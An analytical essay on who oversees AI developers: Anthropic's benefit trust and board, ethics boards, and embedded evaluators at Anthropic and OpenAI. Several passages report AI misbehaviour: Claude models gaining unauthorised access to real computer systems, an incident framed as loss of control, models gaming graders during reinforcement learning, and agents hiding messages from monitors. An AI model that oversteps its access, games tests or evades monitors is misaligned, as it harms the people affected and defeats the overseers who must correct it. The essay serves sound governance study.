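The trust's power comes from a special share that carries no right to profits. The share gives the trustees full control over three of the board's seven seats. They also nominate a director for a fourth seat, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The founders are expected to control that committee.

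Suppose the directors vote on whether to delay a model. The three whom the trust chose on its own want a delay, and the three whom other shareholders elected want to go ahead, so the seventh director decides. If she votes to go ahead, the trustees cannot replace her without the committee's agreement. The trustees formally have four seats, but they can count on only three in a dispute with the founders.

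The founders also have great influence over the other three seats. Anthropic's seven co-founders, all executives, hold a single share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), and a majority decides (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Four founders can therefore decide who fills those seats, however many shares the public buys.

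Nasdaq ordinarily expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power is supposed to check the managers, but it also allows a manager to help choose directors.

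Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told The Irish Times that the changes made before the share sale had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. That seems fair if the seventh director is independent-minded, but the change is larger than he suggests if she usually sides with the founders.

The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. In April 2026 Anthropic said that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, but one of them, Jay Kreps, left in May. By Kingston's count, the trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats.

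### Who can change the trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power, because the trust's work would matter more and the company would have had time to correct early mistakes.

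The last route is meant to protect investors from trustees who misuse their position. It also means the trustees hold their power only while enough stockholders tolerate it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this concern before the company went public.

After the share sale, the people who can overrule the trustees include those the trust is supposed to check. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a special class of shares for votes on certain matters. A founder who wanted to weaken the trust would still have to win over people outside the founding group, and many employees may care about safety more than investors do. But employees work for the founders and would be voting on a dispute involving their own managers.

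The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust loses its share. The Standard reports that the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules, even if the new holder had no duty to Anthropic's mission. But the new holder would choose the directors who interpret those rules.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model, according to Stokel-Walker. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", and gave releasing a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which directors could weigh the public interest. This suggests that the board can decide on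 a launch, but not that it must decide on every one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for dangerous models, has also become less strict. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who criticised OpenAI's oversight, that the third version abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Without a firm commitment that trustees can check the company has kept, more depends on what managers and directors think is safe enough.

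The directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and Delaware law puts the company's business under their direction, so they could presumably order a delay. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It would be sensible to give this committee the right to approve releases, but its existence does not show that it has that right.

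The trustees' powers are less direct. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. They can also ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company may withhold it to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They can then advise managers or replace directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and their share generally carries no vote on other matters.

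Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that a model due for release on Friday can help beginners break into company networks. They can warn the chief executive that afternoon. If he ignores them, they can appeal to the directors, and if the directors also refuse, they can replace three of them. But they would have to find three suitable people, who would have to study the problem and then persuade a fourth director. By then the model might have been in use for weeks.

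The power to appoint directors is therefore better suited to changing how Anthropic behaves over several years than to stopping one release. If the trustees stopped advising managers, they would have little influence over any particular release.

### Whether trustees can judge a launch they advised on

The trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society, but they do not set budgets, direct staff or carry out launches. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Bernanke's work may come closer to management, because Anthropic says he will lend his insight to its economic research. He would still be an adviser if he only commented on a study of job losses, but he would be directing staff if he chose which studies they carried out.

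Even so, supporters of a strict separation would object to the arrangement. Suppose the trustees advise the chief executive to offer a new model to fifty security firms before releasing it to everyone. He and the directors agree. Criminals then steal one firm's password and use the model to attack a hospital. If the trustees remove directors for allowing the plan, they will have to admit that their own advice was bad, so they may decide instead that nobody could have foreseen the theft.

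This is self-review, but much weaker than what the device committee would face after running a launch. The trustees made one suggestion, which the managers could reject, and the managers made all the other choices. The trustees would also be judging the directors on a year or more of performance, not only on this launch.

A ban on advice would leave another source of leniency in place. The trustees choose directors and later decide whether to keep them. If they favour the people they chose, as the supervisors in Schoorman's study did, they will be slow to conclude that one of those directors is too weak to challenge the managers. This would be true even if they had never discussed a launch with anyone at Anthropic.

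A stronger objection to regular contact is that it may create loyalty. A trustee who advises the same executives month after month may come to trust them, and may then choose directors who get on with them. This could happen even if the trustee never gave bad advice, and outsiders would see only that another well-qualified director had been appointed.

The opposite argument is that trustees who never spoke to managers would have little basis for judging the directors. They would know that a model had been released, and perhaps that something had gone wrong, but they would be less likely to know whether a director had asked for more tests or accepted the managers' first answer. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter warn that people appointed to guard a company's mission can harm investors and defeat the mission too, according to Fortune (2026). Guardians who know little about the company seem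 more likely to do such harm.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, executives also have a reason to be more open with the trustees than with a committee that can overrule them. In the earlier example, the chief executive disclosed a problem only if the chance of interference was at most 30%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that his advisers will want to stop a launch after hearing about a problem. He stays silent if they can stop it themselves, but if they have to persuade the board and succeed half the time, the chance of interference is 20%, so he tells them.

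The numbers are invented, but they show a real difficulty. If the trust had firmer control of the board, it could stop more launches, but managers might tell it less. The trustees' right to request information partly solves this, but only if they know what to request. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A trustee would be unlikely to ask about those systems beforehand. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has promised to admit, might notice such a problem without waiting for managers to report it.

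Nobody has shown that the trust's double role has caused a failure at Anthropic, but this is only modest reassurance because the trust's record is short and the trustees' advice is mostly private. According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Dario Amodei has cited the delay of the company's Mythos model as an example of making sacrifices for safety. The delay shows that Anthropic sometimes holds a model back, but it doesn't prove that the trust works, because managers might have delayed the model without any trustees.

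### What separates the advice from the appointments

People who would allow a double role within limits would ask who judges the directors after the trustees have helped shape a decision. The 2023 accounts by Anthropic and by Morley and colleagues describe one group of trustees who both advise managers and appoint directors. Neither account mentions a rule that bars a trustee who advised on a launch from voting later on the directors who allowed it.

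The existing safeguards mainly address other dangers. The ban on owning shares removes a financial motive, and one-year terms let the trustees drop a colleague who has grown too close to management. But if all the trustees gave the advice together, they share the blame for it, and so does everyone who decides whether to reappoint them. The company and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust's agreement in court, which might help if trustees broke their duties but would do little if they were lenient in good faith.

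Frazier therefore aptly calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Most of those trustees have left, but they or their successors chose the current ones after consulting the company. A reluctance to confront the founders could pass from one group of trustees to the next without anyone intending it.

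The risk would be smaller if the trust divided the work. Two trustees could advise on launches, and the other three could decide afterwards whether to keep the directors. Those three would need their own access to staff and records, or they would depend on their colleagues' account. They might still be reluctant to embarrass those colleagues, as the experiments on hiring suggest. The division would also be hard to maintain when somebody left, since there are only five trustees, all part-time.

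A simpler safeguard would be to record the trustees' advice before each major launch, along with the managers' reply, and let an outside reviewer read both if something went wrong. The record would show whether the directors had ignored a warning or followed a bad suggestion. The trust could also require its members to wait a year before taking a job at Anthropic. Under that rule, Cuéllar could not have joined the company's management until August 2027.

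## Ethics boards and outside evaluators at AI developers

AI developers also use ethics boards and, since late 2026, outside evaluators who work inside the company. Few of these people can stop a release, but some work much closer to the engineers than OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees do. They may therefore find and report faults that would otherwise never reach a board, if the developer gives them access and they remain willing to speak up.

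### Boards inside and outside the company

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a group meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. It might advise the directors, review models before release, help assess risks or take reports from whistleblowers. Its members can be employees or outsiders contracted by the company.

Employees on an internal board can get information more easily because they know whom to ask and how the company works. But the company can disband their board whenever it likes, and they may harm their careers by opposing a profitable plan. Members of an external board are freer to object, and their contract can require the company to follow their decisions. However, they need longer to get information, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to sign such a contract. A company that did sign one could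 still ignore the board and accept the penalty for breach.

Members of an internal board can lose their independence without running a project, because the company pays their salaries. The comparison with outside boards rests on reasoning and a handful of cases, so it doesn't show which kind of board stops more faults.

Schuett and colleagues also describe a compromise in which only some board members attend particular teams' meetings. At the device company, one committee member could sit in on the engineers' weekly meeting and hear about the faulty sensor in July, without deciding what to do about it. The other two, who would have no friendships with the engineers to protect, could then use her information when they voted on the launch.

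### When a board's help makes others less careful

An ethics board can help assess risks by pointing out hazards staff have missed, trying to bypass a safety filter or commissioning an outside audit. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they rely on the board. They think this would be especially harmful if the board can only do a quick check.

Suppose a company's safety staff catch 80 of every 100 faults, and a new board catches half of those they miss. Together they catch 90. But if the staff become less careful because the board will also check, and catch only 60 themselves, the total is 80, the same as without the board. With a weaker board, a smaller drop in the number the staff catch cancels the gain. If the board catches only a fifth of what the staff miss, the company is worse off than before once the staff catch fewer than 75.

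The board in this example has no work of its own to defend and may judge everything honestly. A rule against self-review would not prevent the harm, which comes from staff relaxing when the board helps them. Schuett and colleagues suggest countering this with clear expectations and suitable incentives. A company could also require staff to complete and sign their own assessment before the board begins, so that anyone can later see what each of them missed. Nobody has measured how much staff at AI developers relax in this way, and the effect could be small.

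### Axon's board and Meta's

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an eleven-member ethics board that held two official meetings a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In June 2022, nine of the eleven resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

The resignations show that people who take a company's money can still act against it. But the members had no chance to judge the plan before the announcement, and by leaving they gave up whatever influence they had. Later that year Axon announced a new body, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, to give feedback on a limited number of products. By 2023 it had eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain.

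Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 it was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, so the board is not fully separate from management, but no Meta executive pays a member directly.

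The Oversight Board's power covers decisions about content, so it would have done little to stop a plan like Axon's. But like a German supervisory board, it can make binding decisions without taking over the work. This is because Meta's staff first decide what to remove and later carry out the board's rulings.

### What embedded evaluators are supposed to do

Embedded evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, so they could combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's freedom to object. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for them in an essay on 12 September 2026. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to check whether developers keep their safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

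The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face showed how little outside evaluators can read in a short visit. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents often left out key details or got things wrong. People who worked at the company for months could read more of the records themselves.

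### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Accenture's tasks include trying to make the models misbehave and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

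Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with the firm and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The companies also agreed to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments. If Faculty's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they could reduce their Accenture colleagues' sales.

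These sales could also lead to self-review. Suppose Accenture's consultants install Claude at a bank and set up the safeguards. Six months later, an evaluator from Faculty finds that customers can get Claude to reveal account details. She has to decide whether the model or her own firm's installation is at fault, and either finding would hurt the firm's business.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter set three minimum conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, since a joint business group with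 30,000 trained staff would count as significant commercial business.

Anthropic treats some of this commercial experience as an advantage, saying that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that knowledge to the evaluations. That is plausible, just as a director who knows an industry may be a better monitor. But Accenture could have the same knowledge without a joint business group that profits from Claude.

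Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but concedes that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for that. The agreement is not exclusive, and the company was also discussing pilot projects that METR and other nonprofits would pay for themselves, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. An evaluator with no sales at stake would be a useful check on Accenture, especially if both examined the same model.

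Critics have also questioned the independence of nonprofit evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR had an unpaid agreement to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A company can therefore influence what an evaluator publishes without paying it, although METR kept the final decision.

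### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the groups would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, records from its monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

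The most detailed public terms are those for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the group's people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and study whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

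Apollo can examine only agreed questions, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

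These limits matter because an evaluator may not know whom to ask. An evaluator who could read messages across OpenAI might have connected the warning signs that separate teams saw before the Hugging Face attack. If she could speak only to approved staff, her success would depend on whether they included the right team. An engineer might also keep a concern to himself if he expected the company to know about the conversation in advance.

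OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Some limits are reasonable, since a casual conversation could stray into unrelated secret projects. But the company could require assessors to keep such secrets, as it presumably does with its own employees.

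METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible groups. But his *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that the programme falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised. The published terms support him, because an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague.

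### What the assessors may publish

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding looks bad. Apollo may then explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to employees' remarks. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that his team switched off a monitor for two days to finish a training run sooner. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the records are missing, Apollo can report only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions, so readers would not learn that the monitor had been off.

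The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer can be mistaken or hold a grudge, but it is a large concession to the company under examination. It also affects the kind of information that makes embedding evaluators worthwhile. An outside tester can find many faults in a finished model but is unlikely to hear what happened on a particular night.

OpenAI may also have more reason than it had in September to control what its staff tell outsiders. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An employee's published remark could become evidence in such a case.

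*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But a company that is slow to fix a fault could benefit from the delay, so the delay should have a fixed limit, and a shorter one for findings that would not help an attacker.

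Apollo's best protection may be its right to explain the limits on its work. It can tell readers that OpenAI withheld something and continue the assessment, whereas the members of Axon's board made their objection public by resigning. The right is less useful if Apollo's assessors don't know that information is missing.

### When helping with a fix becomes management

OpenAI has not given any of the four groups the power to decide whether it trains or releases a model, so none has taken over that part of management. But they differ in how much they help with the work they assess.

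| Group | Task at OpenAI | What it might later have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models undermine their controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Mostly OpenAI's work |
| METR | Look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Mostly OpenAI's work |
| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Tests that it helped to improve |
| Goodfire | Watch training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to correct it | Models that it helped to correct |

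Suppose an evaluator discovers that OpenAI's monitors miss messages that agents hide in ordinary files. Reporting the gap is oversight. If she recommends scanning every file, she is giving advice, which OpenAI can refuse. If she writes the scanner herself, she has helped build a safeguard, and someone else should judge whether it works. If she then decides which of its alerts the staff may ignore, she is running part of OpenAI's safety work.

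Goodfire goes furthest in this direction. It studies how models process information internally, and OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

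Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, and a ban on such work would be a real loss. But Goodfire's later approval of a model would not be an independent opinion. OpenAI presents all four groups as independent assessors, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. OpenAI's researchers might also watch a training run less carefully if they knew Goodfire was watching it, an effect Schuett and colleagues warned about.

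Repeated testing can mislead even a perfectly honest evaluator. If researchers keep adjusting a model until Goodfire's tools detect no problems, they may have removed only the signs that those tools can detect. Apollo Research describes earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what would satisfy a grader over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. A model can become better at passing a test without becoming safer, so the final assessment should include tests that the researchers have never used in training.

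Apollo has a milder version of Goodfire's problem. It had already tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming, so it might be embarrassed to find a weakness that it had missed. But it has far less to defend than if it had designed the methods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods. These could help when people move between the assessors and the company, but a waiting period for individuals would not stop a group from judging a safeguard that it had built.

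### Outside audits under the White House accord

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord adds outside audits and board oversight to the safety checks done by the companies' own staff, according to 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

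A board with the power to stop a release depends on what it hears, so it can benefit from an outside auditor, who lacks that power but can spend months reading records. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff, would gain a great deal if outside assessors reported to it directly. It could also choose the assessors, approve the list of employees they may interview and settle disputes about redactions. These would be oversight tasks, because the committee would be arranging a review of the managers' work rather than doing that work.

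An audit's value would also depend on whether the auditor may design or run the safeguards it examines. Under a rule like GAO's for auditors of public money, Goodfire could help correct a model as long as another group judged whether the correction worked, but no evaluator could operate OpenAI's monitors and then certify them. Since only a few groups have the necessary skills, the rule could apply to each safeguard separately, so that a group could build one and audit another.

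The companies may end up writing such rules themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an AI safety standards body without government oversight, possibly by the end of 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies know best what an evaluator would need to see. But if the new body also decided how much evaluators may see and publish, company managers would be setting the limits of their own oversight.
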